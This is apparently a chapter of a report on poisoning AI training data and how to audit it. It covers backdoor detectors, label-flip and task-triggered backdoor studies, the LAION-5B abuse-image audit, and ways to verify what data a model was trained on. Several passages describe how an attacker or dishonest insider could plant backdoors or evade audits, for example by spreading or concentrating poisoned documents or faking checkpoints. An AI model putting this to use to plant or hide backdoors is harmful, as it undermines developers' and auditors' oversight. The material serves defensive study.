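A filter can check every document, so it avoids the risk that a sample will contain none of the poisoned ones. Its usefulness depends on how much poisoned data it removes and how much good data it removes along with it.

If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must supply 250,000. That would be a serious obstacle for someone posting comments on other people's websites, who would have to try about 190 million pages instead of 190,000 at the success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated. A state with its own websites would have much less difficulty. The Pravda network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, so 250,000 is less than a month's output.

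The 99.9% figure is also hard to establish. Developers can measure how much known poison a filter catches, but a new attack may look nothing like the examples they tested. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise exercises in which security companies try to poison leading models. These would give a more realistic estimate of the catch rate than tests on old examples, though only for the methods those companies thought of.

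If the filter also removes 1% of good documents by mistake, a corpus of a billion documents would lose 10 million. A corpus of 11 trillion tokens would lose about 110 billion, more than the entire midtraining stage of Olmo 3. Developers could probably accept this loss in pretraining, since their ordinary filters already discard most web pages. Which documents they lose matters more. A filter that flags unusual strings of characters might remove little news but a lot of computer code, chemistry and writing in less common languages. Losses also add up across filters, so ten independent filters that each wrongly removed 1% of the good data would together remove nearly 10% of it.

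False alarms make it hard to learn anything from a single flagged document. If the attacker supplied only 250 poisoned documents, the filter would reject about 10 million good ones along with them. Only one in 40,000 rejected documents would be poisoned, and there would be too many for anyone to investigate them all.

If an attacker supplies 250,000 documents to get 250 past the filter, the rest make up about 2.4% of all rejects. A random sample of 4,000 rejects would then include nearly 100 poisoned documents, whereas a sample of the finished corpus would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of including even one. An auditor looking for signs of an attack should therefore ask for the rejected data as well as the data the developer kept. This works only if the filter catches most of that attacker's poison and the developer still has the rejects.

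### How detectors look for poison

Some detectors look for words that don't belong. They delete each word of a document in turn and use a language model to measure how much more predictable the remaining text becomes. In a loan application containing the words "harbour bluebell", deleting "bluebell" would probably make the sentence much more predictable, so the detector would flag it. The method works well on triggers made of rare strings but less well on triggers that fit naturally into the text. It also tends to flag surnames, typing errors and technical terms.

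Other detectors examine a trained model's internal representations, which are the long lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each input. Inputs that the network treats as similar have similar lists. If the model has learned to respond to a trigger, the lists for poisoned examples often form a cluster, apart from those for clean examples in the same category. The detector searches for such clusters and removes the examples in them. This requires training a model on the suspect data first, and a cluster may only reflect an ordinary topic or writing style.

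In a third approach, investigators start with a bad answer the model gave and estimate which training examples made it more likely. For each example, they calculate how training on it would shift the model's parameters and whether that shift would make the bad answer more likely. The simplest version takes about as much computation as training on the whole corpus once more. Because the method requires a known bad answer, it is better for investigating an incident than for approving a dataset.

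Good records make tracing more useful. The companion standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation tells companies to label each batch of training data and to record the web address of every item taken from a website. An investigator who traced a backdoor to one page could then look up everything else in the training data from the same site.

None of these methods is reliable enough to certify that a dataset is free of poison, and some poisoned data has survived filters that researchers had set up to look for it.

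### When the better detector gives the less safe model

Researchers usually compare detectors by how well they separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, also removed the examples each detector flagged, trained a new model on the rest and tested whether the backdoor still worked. Detectors that separated the examples better did not always produce safer models.

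One study tested an attack that changes only labels, so a crowd worker or an outside labelling company could carry it out. The study used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories such as dogs, trucks and deer. Changing 1,500 labels, or 3%, was enough to plant a backdoor. When a picture of a truck carried the trigger, a faint pattern across the whole image, the model classified it as a deer 99.7% of the time. The model's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about three percentage points.

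One of their detectors compares each picture with the 20 others most similar to it and counts how many have a different label. A picture labeled "cat" is suspicious if most of the pictures similar to it are labeled "dog". The result depends on the model used to measure similarity. The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen poisoned example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

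| Model that judged which pictures were similar | Score on dogs mislabelled as cats |
|---|---|
| Trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| Public model that had never seen the labels | 0.967 |
| Trained on the correct labels | 0.995 |

The model trained on poisoned labels was almost useless for finding them, because it had learned to classify the mislabelled dogs as cats. The last row is only a comparison, since anyone who already had the correct labels would not need a detector. Auditors should therefore avoid relying on a model that the developer trained on the data under inspection.

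Dey and Islam then looked at how much data had to be deleted to remove the backdoor. SPECTRE, the defence that the attack's inventors recommend, cut the success rate of the truck attack to about 1%, but only by deleting a fifth of every category. A simpler detector uses the public model to compare each picture with the average picture in every category, and flags those that fit another category better than their own. It deleted 6% of the data and left a more accurate and safer model. It worked less well on three other pairs of categories, where about a quarter of the attack survived.

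Confident Learning, an established method, scored higher than this detector at telling poisoned labels from clean ones on two of the four pairs. Yet for dogs and cats, the attack succeeded 2.6 times as often when the model was trained on data cleaned by Confident Learning rather than by this detector. One likely reason is that the score measures the ranking of all 50,000 examples, while a defender deletes only those near the top. Another is that some poisoned examples may matter more to the backdoor than others. Beyond a certain point, removing more of the poison did not weaken the attack further.

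The detector that did best against the ordinary attack was also the first to fail against an attacker who knew how it worked. Publishing the exact test used in an audit may therefore make it less effective, but if the auditor keeps it secret, readers have to take more of the audit on trust.

The study covers one small image dataset and four pairs of categories, so its percentages are weak evidence about web text. When the researchers tried a different published trigger, the attack worked only 32% of the time instead of the reported 99.9%, so such results depend heavily on the details. The difference between finding poison and making a model safe should matter for language models too, but it is much harder to measure there. Checking whether a filter helped requires retraining the model, which is cheap for a small image classifier but very expensive for a leading chatbot. An auditor would have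 to test smaller models instead, even though experiments have found that a model's size can greatly change how well a backdoor works.

### Testing the finished model

Tests of the finished model can find harmful behaviour even if no one has recognised the data that caused it. The 2025 standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation requires companies to check their models regularly for backdoors. But the assessor looks only for documents describing a method and records of its use, and the standard doesn't specify how well the method must work. The standard's other tests use banks of questions about the 31 risks, and these questions are unlikely to contain an attacker's secret trigger.

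*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents a test for poisoning in which a particular task, rather than a trigger phrase, sets off the behaviour. For example, a model might mention the same town whenever somebody asks for a short poem, and behave normally otherwise. The auditor doesn't know the task or the planted content, and cannot see the training data. The test compares the fine-tuned model with its base model.

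It begins by narrowing down the tasks. The researchers assembled 4,229 prompts covering 141 tasks, and had the base model write a short continuation of each. Both models then read the same text, and at every step the software compared the probabilities they gave to the next token. The measure of difference was

½ D(p, m) + ½ D(q, m)

where p and q are the two models' probabilities, m is the average of the two, and D measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The result is zero if the models agree completely. The three tasks with the largest average difference go on to the next stage.

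A large difference alone does not show that a model is poisoned, because fine-tuning on clean data also changes a model. The software therefore collects several answers from both models on each of the three tasks. It looks for phrases of up to six words that keep appearing in the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the base model's, ignoring those that repeat the prompt. If such a phrase appears in at least 60% of the answers, the software reports that the model is poisoned and names the task and the phrase.

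The team tested the method on 216 poisoned models, half based on Meta's Llama 3.1 and half on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Each was trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The planted content was a name, an animal, a place or a year, sometimes within a full sentence and sometimes varying from answer to answer. The method found the right task and the planted content across a range of these settings, and it raised few false alarms on clean models. It worked best when the attack was strong. Giving the auditor access to the models' internal workings did not help the auditor find the task, which is encouraging for outside auditors who can only query a model.

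The researchers also used the 60% threshold to define a successful attack, so the test is not designed to find a bias that appears in only a few answers. It also assumes that the poisoned task is among the 141 on the list. An auditor with access to the fine-tuning data could have read all 1,050 examples in a few days, so the test is most useful to someone without that access, such as a company buying a fine-tuned model from a supplier.

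The comparison also works only if the base model is clean. If the poisoned data entered during pretraining, both models may have learned the same behaviour. The planted phrase would then appear in the base model's answers too, and the test would discard it as normal.

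## Outside audits of real datasets

Researchers who test detectors usually plant the poison themselves, so they know it is there. Outside auditors don't have that advantage, but they have still found serious faults, mostly in datasets that anyone can download. The best-known case is LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched it for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and found hundreds of known images that its makers had missed.

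### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, could examine the list without permission because LAION, the non-profit that compiled it, had published it. The work began in September 2023 with a tip from another researcher who had noticed a suspicious caption. US law forbids even researchers to look for or view such images, so the team had to search without seeing any.

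In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel explains that his team used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that computes a fingerprint from a picture's appearance and compares it with those of known abuse images. The service accepted about five web addresses a second, so checking the whole list would have taken 37 years. The team therefore started with pictures that LAION's own software had rated as probably indecent. They sent any matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally look at such material.

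The dataset also included the numbers a model uses to represent each picture. The team used these to find the pictures most similar to each confirmed one, which gave them hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA. They used a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, to find images that nobody had catalogued. They also compared LAION's records with exact hashes of known images from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

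The search found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The confirmed images made up about one in six million entries, so a random sample of 4,000 would have had less than one chance in a thousand of including any. Thiel could find such rare images because child protection organisations had already catalogued many of them, and he could use LAION's ratings to decide where to start.

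The true number was probably higher. About 30% of the addresses the team checked no longer worked, and the catalogues are incomplete. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the dataset held two to five times as many abuse images as the search found.

By then LAION-5B had been in public use for at least 16 months, and developers had trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, on part of it. In 2021 LAION's lead engineer had already acknowledged that its filters might not have removed everything illegal. In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models, and a LAION engineer replied seven months later. Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for such images and had found none. Their failure to find any proved little, because they didn't have the right tools.

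LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December, the day before Stanford published the findings (LAION, 2023). It later complained that it had heard about them from a journalist only a day earlier, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, because earlier notice would have let LAION remove the links sooner, but its slow response to the 2022 report makes it less clear that it would have done so.

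### What the cleanup could and couldn't fix

If LAION had deleted only the links to abuse images, anyone with an old copy of the list could have compared the two versions to find those links. LAION (2024) therefore deleted tens of millions of other entries at the same time. It released the corrected dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, eight months after withdrawing the original.

LAION matched its records against 16.2 million hashes from child protection organisations, along with others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. It could do this without opening any of the links because it had computed hashes of its own images in early 2023. It had computed them in response to the study by Carlini and colleagues, to stop attackers from poisoning the dataset by swapping in new pictures.

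LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands of such links. But the figure doesn't rule out Thiel's higher guess, because it covers only images that the organisations had already catalogued. Exact hashes also miss altered copies, which may be why LAION matched only 1,714 of the 3,114 hashes that Thiel supplied.

The cleanup also came too late for models already trained on the data. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm was in those models, and that people had probably built thousands of others from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing such models where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reported that Runway, which had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face only in 2024. LAION also could not recall the copies of the dataset that others had already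 downloaded.

The same method would probably not catch a competent poisoner. Carlini and colleagues tested poison made of ordinary pictures with misleading captions, and those pictures would not match anything in a catalogue of illegal images.

Thiel also checked the addresses only in late 2023, so the search would have missed poisoned pictures that an attacker had served from an expired domain but removed before then. To find them, an auditor would need the developer's own copy of the pictures, or at least hashes from the time of the download. The search for similar pictures would be more useful, because an auditor who had found one poisoned picture could use it to look for the rest.

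### Missing licences and uncertain sources

An audit of licences shows how poor the records of training data can be. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 popular collections. They used only public material, mainly academic papers and the datasets' pages on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code.

For each dataset, an annotator collected every reported licence. The annotator then looked for one that the creators had applied to the data itself, since a licence for the accompanying code doesn't necessarily cover the data. If there were several, the strictest counted. Volunteers also went through about 500 papers to record where the text originally came from.

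The websites listed no licence for about 70% of the datasets. The auditors reduced that share to 30% by finding licences that the websites had not recorded.

| Website | No licence listed | Too permissive, by the auditors' count | Restricted datasets listed as open to commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% | 58 of 432 |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% | 122 of 432 |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% | 7 of 432 |

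The third column includes many datasets for which the website listed no licence at all, so it is easy to misread. The last column, calculated from the audit's figures, counts only clear contradictions. It covers the 432 datasets that the auditors classed as limited to non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face listed more than a quarter of these as open to commercial use. Even this share depends on a legal judgement, because the auditors treated text generated by OpenAI's models as non-commercial, and it is disputed whether OpenAI's terms bind people who didn't generate the text themselves.

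The auditors published their records with a search tool. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of public domain and openly licensed text, used the tool to select datasets with an open licence and recognised public domain sources. The Initiative has since extended its work to speech and video datasets, tracking how their sources and restrictions have changed.

This kind of audit would not stop an attacker who gave poisoned data a valid licence and a plausible description, because the auditors relied on what creators said about their datasets and looked at very little of the data. Some descriptions were also incomplete, since about 7% of the datasets drew on web pages that the creators did not identify.

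The records would be more useful after someone had found poisoned data. Developers repackage datasets into larger collections, some containing more than 400, and often lose track of the original sources. If one dataset turned out to be poisoned, an investigator could use the audit to find the collections that included it.

### Searching a dataset without receiving a copy

Most commercial developers don't publish their training data. They worry about privacy, security and giving away trade secrets, so outsiders can usually do little more than question the finished model. EleutherAI, a research group known for open language models, and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, tried a compromise in which the outsider writes the search and the data's owner runs it. They used PySyft, a free program from OpenMined, which works as follows:

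1. The owner gives the outside evaluator mock data, which has the same structure as the real data but invented contents.
2. The evaluator writes a program to analyse the data and tests it on the mock data.
3. The evaluator sends the program to the owner.
4. The owner reads the program and either approves it or asks for changes.
5. The owner's computers run the approved program on the real data.
6. The owner inspects the results and releases them to the evaluator.

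EleutherAI hosted a private dataset of more than 200,000 documents for the trial. Most were ordinary web text, but the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had supplied some with a lot of information about three biological agents. The organisers chose fairly harmless agents as stand-ins for dangerous ones: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV).

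The evaluator searched for each by keyword, using a standard method called TF-IDF. In its usual form, it gives a word in a document the score

f × ln(N/d)

where f is how often the word appears in the document, N is the number of documents in the dataset and d is the number that contain the word. A document therefore scores highly if it repeatedly uses a word that is rare elsewhere.

| Search term | Documents returned | Share of returned documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
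|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 0.01% | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 0.03% | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 0.03% | 21% | 57% |

These percentages are based on very few documents. The search for RSV returned about 60, of which perhaps seven were relevant. EleutherAI says the purpose was only to learn whether the dataset contained any of the material, and the searches were good enough for that. The evaluator received a summary of the results and never saw the documents.

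The trial showed that an outsider can get a useful answer about private data without holding a copy, but everyone involved was cooperating. EleutherAI's list of future work includes a way for evaluators to be confident that the owner ran the agreed program on the promised data. Without one, a dishonest owner could run the program on a cleaned copy or leave out embarrassing results at the last step. Cryptographic methods may help with the first problem.

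The approval step also makes poisoning by insiders harder to detect. The owner reads the auditor's program before it runs, so a dishonest manager or employee with access to the program would learn what the auditor was looking for and could remove or disguise the evidence first. This matters little when the fault is accidental.

The trial did not test a search for poison or a search on the scale of a commercial corpus, which contains billions of documents. The evaluator also knew which words to look for, whereas an attacker would keep a trigger secret. An evaluator who can see only mock data can't spot oddities by browsing the real data, and can't easily tell what a search has missed. EleutherAI therefore advises evaluators to measure how well a search works on other data first. Evaluators can also go beyond keyword searches, because PySyft can run any analysis written in Python, including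 one that looks for unusual documents.

### Audits that did look for poison

An outside audit has found a backdoor in a real image dataset, although apparently nobody planted it. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. They reasoned that if only one picture in 10,000 is poisoned, a random batch of 1,024 will rarely contain two. The trigger makes the model represent a poisoned picture very differently from clean ones, so its representation will usually be far from all the others in its batch.

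Their software measures how far each picture is from its 16th nearest neighbour and compares this with the same distance for each of those neighbours. A ratio well above 1 marks the picture as an outlier. Poison is hard to find by sampling because it is rare, but that rarity makes it easier to detect with this method.

The researchers first tried this on poisoned data they had planted themselves. With one common type of model, the best versions rated a poisoned picture as more suspicious than a clean one at least 97% of the time. These versions did less well with another type of model and against some subtler attacks. In most cases, deleting the most suspicious 10% of the data and retraining cut the attack's success rate to below 1%.

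They then ran the test on the original data, without planting anything, and looked at the highest-scoring pictures. The data was the 2018 set of 3.3 million images that Carlini and colleagues had checked for signs of tampering. Many of the outliers were placeholders for images that were no longer available. The team also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. These made up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the share that had been enough for a deliberate backdoor in earlier experiments.

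To test whether models had learned it, the researchers used software to reconstruct a trigger pattern. When they added such a pattern to unrelated photographs, their own model gave the birthday-cake answer 92% of the time. A public model trained on a related dataset of 12 million images did so 99% of the time, with a pattern reconstructed from that model. These rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because software can also construct patterns that fool a model with no backdoor. Still, the audit found a suspicious group of pictures that nobody had known to look for.

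The scan took 15 minutes on four powerful processors, but the team first had to train a model on the suspect data, which took about 100 processor-hours. LAION-5B is roughly 2,000 times larger than that dataset. The test also can't distinguish an attack from an accident, so an auditor would have to investigate where the pictures came from.

Audits of web text have mostly started from lists of known sources. DFRLab searched for propaganda sites, and Zhang and colleagues searched for crawler traps. Both found them, but neither search would have detected an operation that nobody had yet identified.

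The largest such audit looked for state media, most of which isn't data poisoning. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the FineWeb corpora for pages from 1,183 web addresses belonging to state and public media. They found 118 million pages, or 58 million after removing repeats from different crawls. Such pages made up 0.19% of the English data by 2025, but the share was far higher in some languages, such as Uyghur (17.8%) and Belarusian (7.8%).

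They also found that among these English pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. This partly reflects how they classified the outlets. They applied 2025 labels to every year, and the group of US broadcasters that includes Voice of America had only just moved into the controlled category. With 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%. The researchers attribute the recent jump mainly to independent publishers blocking crawlers. Propaganda can therefore become a larger part of the news in a corpus even if nobody publishes more of it.

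A list of addresses also misses text that has spread to other websites, and most of the Chinese state-media material that Waight and colleagues found had spread this way. An auditor looking for copied propaganda should therefore compare the text as well as the addresses. Neither method would detect previously unpublished text that an attacker wrote to poison the data.

### How far this evidence reaches

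Outside audits have worked best when someone could define the faults in advance. Thiel had fingerprints of illegal images, the licence auditors had definitions of permitted use, and DFRLab had the addresses of propaganda sites. The makers of the datasets could have run many of these checks themselves, so the outsiders mainly contributed expertise and a willingness to look. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have filtered out all the catalogued abuse images while building its list if it had consulted a child safety organisation.

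Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. He suspected that private datasets had the same problem to varying degrees, though Fortune (2023) noted that the team had scanned no other dataset for the report. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection later found abuse images in NudeNet, another public collection, which had been available for download since June 2019. Nobody has been able to inspect most private datasets in the same way, so these findings don't show that open datasets are worse.

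There is much less evidence that audits can catch poison that someone has deliberately hidden. The birthday-cake pictures show that an auditor can find a backdoor without knowing its trigger, but they were near-copies with identical captions, and nobody had tried to hide them. None of these audits identified a backdoor that an attacker had secretly planted, and nobody can tell whether the datasets contained none or the auditors missed them.

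Researchers could narrow that uncertainty by planting harmless test backdoors in a private copy of a dataset, giving the copy to auditors without describing the backdoors, and counting how many the auditors found. The EleutherAI trial came closest to this. Its organisers knew which documents were relevant, so they could measure what the search missed, but they had told the evaluator what to search for.

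## Proving which data a model was trained on

A clean dataset is evidence about a model only if the developer trained the model on that dataset and nothing else. A dishonest developer could show an auditor one dataset and train on another, or train on the audited one with a few hundred documents added. The main suspects in this kind of deception are managers and employees, because text that an outsider planted on the web would already be in the dataset the auditor receives. Researchers have proposed several ways to tie a model to its training data, ranging from ordinary file records to mathematical proofs. The strictest methods could expose a secret addition of 250 documents, but none can show whether the declared data itself contained poison.

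### Hashes, signatures and logs

The cheapest method is to keep a record of every file. The developer stores a hash of each dataset, which is a short code computed from the data. If anyone alters the data, recomputing the hash gives a different code. A digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, shows who vouched for that version. A provenance log lists each change to the data and who made it.

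Suppose a contractor delivers 10,000 sample loan summaries on Monday, and 300 of them plant the "harbour bluebell" backdoor. The developer computes the file's hash, shortened here to 7f3a, and signs it. An auditor who recomputes the hash on Friday gets 7f3a again, which shows that nobody has changed the file since Monday, but the 300 poisoned summaries are still in it. If an employee had deleted them on Wednesday, the clean file would have had a different hash and failed the check.

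In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK recommended such records to organisations that use AI. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) advises keeping data in a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite, and having each person sign the changes they make. It also advises developers to check the database's certificate before every training run and stop if the check fails. It suggests that anyone buying a dataset or model consider asking for a formal certificate that it contains no known compromised data, though a supplier could truthfully sign one without ever having checked for poisoning.

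Some of the agencies' advice is weaker for web data, which has no original version to hash. They suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. That would stop an attacker who controls a few domains, but it would favour anything a state has spread widely, such as the Chinese state-media text that Waight and colleagues found mostly outside official sites. The agencies also suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" a few poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean data made almost no difference to a simple backdoor.

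A hash of a dataset doesn't show that anyone trained a model on it. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that records which dataset a model was trained on. An engineer submits a dataset, a model and settings to a training platform, which runs the job and signs a record containing the files' hashes. Anyone who later receives one of the files can check it against the record. The prototype handles only fairly simple tasks with images and tables, and people who use the record have to trust whoever runs the platform. That may be acceptable when a customer rents the platform from another company, but the record doesn't help if a dishonest developer owns the platform.

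### Checking a record of the training run

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a check that relies less on the developer's honesty, which they call proof of training data. It has five steps:

1. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training. These copies are called checkpoints. Afterwards, the developer gives the verifier the checkpoints, the data, the code and the settings.
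2. The verifier computes a hash from the whole dataset and uses it to generate the model's random starting values and the order of the training data. Both must match the developer's record.
3. For each stretch of training between two checkpoints, the verifier tests whether the later checkpoint has memorised some of the data from that stretch.
4. The verifier looks for sudden jumps in the model's parameters or in how well it predicts text it has not seen.
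5. The verifier retrains any suspicious stretches, along with a few chosen at random, and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints.

Deriving the order of the training data from the dataset's hash makes it hard for a dishonest developer to find an innocent dataset that could have produced the finished model. Changing even one character of a dataset would change the model's starting values and the entire order, so the developer can't keep adjusting a false dataset until it matches the model.

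The memorisation test relies on the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. For each training example, the verifier calculates

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the example

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Choi and colleagues found that memorisation normally peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on an example, and then fades. A fabricated checkpoint has no such peak.

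The researchers tested the method mainly on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, divided into 18 stretches of about 490 million tokens each. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models and fainter near the end of training.

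| Deception | What exposed it in the GPT-2 tests |
|---|---|
| Joining parts of two training runs to hide the data from one | A jump in the parameters, and no memorisation of earlier data |
| Inventing checkpoints to smooth over that jump | No memorisation peak at the invented checkpoints |
| Skipping 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in a stretch | Too little memorisation |
| Adding 5% or 50% of undeclared data to a stretch | A jump in the parameters, then retraining |

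The memorisation tests used 1% of the data and took about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Retraining on just one of the 18 stretches would add another 5.6%. Retraining is hard to avoid, because Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *OVIG* that a dishonest trainer could pass the memorisation test when it was the verifier's only check.

### How small an addition it can detect

The memorisation test can't find undeclared data, since the verifier doesn't know which text to test. Retraining can reveal it, because the added data changes the model's parameters. But repeating the same stretch of training on the same data never gives exactly the same parameters, so the verifier has to accept small differences. An addition that changes the parameters by less than this tolerance will go undetected.

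The smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested on GPT-2 was 5% of one stretch, or about 25 million tokens of computer code. The 250 documents Souly and colleagues used for their gibberish backdoor contained about 420,000 tokens, less than a fiftieth as many. In a Pythia model, retraining also revealed an addition of one thirty-second of a stretch, still a much larger share than 250 documents would be.

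| Undeclared addition to the GPT-2 run | Tokens | Share of a stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest tested | 25 million | 5% |
| 250 documents, all in one stretch | 420,000 | 0.09% |
| 250 documents, spread over all 18 stretches | 23,000 in each | 0.005% |

The method's exact limit is unknown because the team didn't test anything smaller. They say it doesn't cover small additions and can't yet detect inserted backdoors. They were more concerned with large deceptions, such as a developer who hides how much computing it used or trains on a lot of material about cyberattacks, and the method is better suited to those than to poisoning.

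### Replaying the training exactly

The tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers. A machine that kept only three significant figures would round 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice would still give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so the results of two runs of the same training gradually diverge even when both are done honestly.

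*Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a software library that makes every chip do the additions in the same order. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, used RepOps to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Their company, Gensyn, published the training data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 parameter updates. Anyone can rerun an update on an ordinary computer and should get the same result to the last digit. Rerunning all of the training is too much for one such computer, so the team wants many volunteers to check different updates.

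Exact replay needs no tolerance, so even one undeclared document should change the result of the step it was in. Suppose an insider secretly added 250 documents at random points in a run of 18,000 steps, the length of the GPT-2 run. If the developer saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, a verifier could replay three of the 180 intervals, chosen at random. The chance that at least one of these intervals contains an added document is about 98.5%, and the verifier would repeat only 1.7% of the training.

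The insider could instead put all 250 documents into one interval, which would reduce the chance of detection to 1.7%. But that might weaken the backdoor, because Souly and colleagues found signs that concentrating the poison is inefficient. The verifier must also choose the intervals only after the developer has submitted a fixed record of the run. Otherwise, the developer could keep those intervals clean.

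In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) applied exact replay to fine-tuning that a customer pays another company to do. They reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, so the method isn't limited to small models. Random checks are less effective if only a few steps are bad, just as a small sample of documents usually misses rare poison. An auditor who randomly checks 10 of 200 steps has a 5% chance of finding a bad one if there is only one, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten. To have a 90% chance of finding a single bad step, the auditor would have to check 180 of the 200.

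Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by prioritizing steps with unusual changes in the loss or unusually large or small updates. This shortened audits by 49% and 67% in two tests where the dishonest company had altered a training setting. But it made the audit 38% longer when the company had skipped some updates, because skipped updates rarely looked unusual. The researchers didn't show whether a few added documents would stand out.

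Checking a developer's logs without rerunning any of the training isn't enough. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) found that statistical tests couldn't distinguish fabricated logs from honest ones if the forger copied genuine statistics. Only rerunning parts of the training exposed the forgeries, although the researchers tested this on models with at most 500,000 parameters.

Exact arithmetic is slower than normal training. According to *Verde*, when a second party repeats the whole job this way, the total computation is at least twice, but less than ten times, that of the original job. Su and colleagues therefore allow for rounding but measure it more carefully. They recorded how much honest runs differ on ten kinds of processor, then flagged larger differences in the updates calculated from the training data. Checking 5% of a fine-tuning run with a committee of five added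 an estimated 14.3% to the computation, though this estimate covers the training of only 25 million of a model's 4 billion parameters. The method caught every shortcut in their main tests, including small changes to the training text.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

All these replay methods require the verifier to see the training data, which most commercial developers keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this requirement because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

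For example, suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and Ben, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. Ben hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

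In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) applied such proofs to training, using mathematics instead of repeated questions. In their system, ZKAudit, the developer publishes hashes of the dataset and the finished model, along with a proof that training on that dataset produced that model. An auditor can then ask the developer to run any program on the data and the model. The developer returns the result with a second proof that the program ran on the same hidden data. This would prevent a dishonest owner from searching a cleaned copy of the data instead, which was possible in the EleutherAI trial. The auditor learns only the result and the model's general design.

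| Question | Material | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does a film recommender rank an item unfairly low? | About 15,000 samples | $10.59 |
| Do any training pictures resemble a copyright holder's work? | 1,020 pictures of flowers | $108 |
| How would recommendations change under different training? | 900,188 film ratings, two training runs | $8,456 |

Checking a proof takes about a hundredth of a second, but producing one is slow. For the most accurate version of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' image model, proving a single training step on one picture took 328 seconds. They point out that their most expensive audit cost only 0.07% of the $13 million that an average financial audit of an S&P 500 company costs. The comparison is generous, because that $8,456 audit covered a small film recommender, not a large company's main product.

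In principle, a developer could use this system to prove that every document in a secret corpus had passed a particular poison filter, though the proof would be only as useful as the filter. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that ZKAudit doesn't protect against data poisoning, because the proof is just as valid if the hidden dataset contains poison. Xia and colleagues likewise say that their audit can't catch poison in the declared data.

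By 2026 such proofs had become faster, but not for the full training of a large language model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls proving training "substantially harder" than proving that a model produced a particular output. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), Liang, Guo and colleagues describe proofs of full training as "prohibitively expensive" for transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Their own system proves how well a hidden model scores on text that the auditor chooses after the developer has fixed the model. They estimate the proof time by adding up timings for the main parts of the calculation, and get 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over a billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof is much faster because it leaves out the training, but it can't show which data the developer used. Xia and colleagues mention two recent systems,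 VFT and VeriLoRA, that do prove training, but only a light form of fine-tuning that changes a small set of added parameters.

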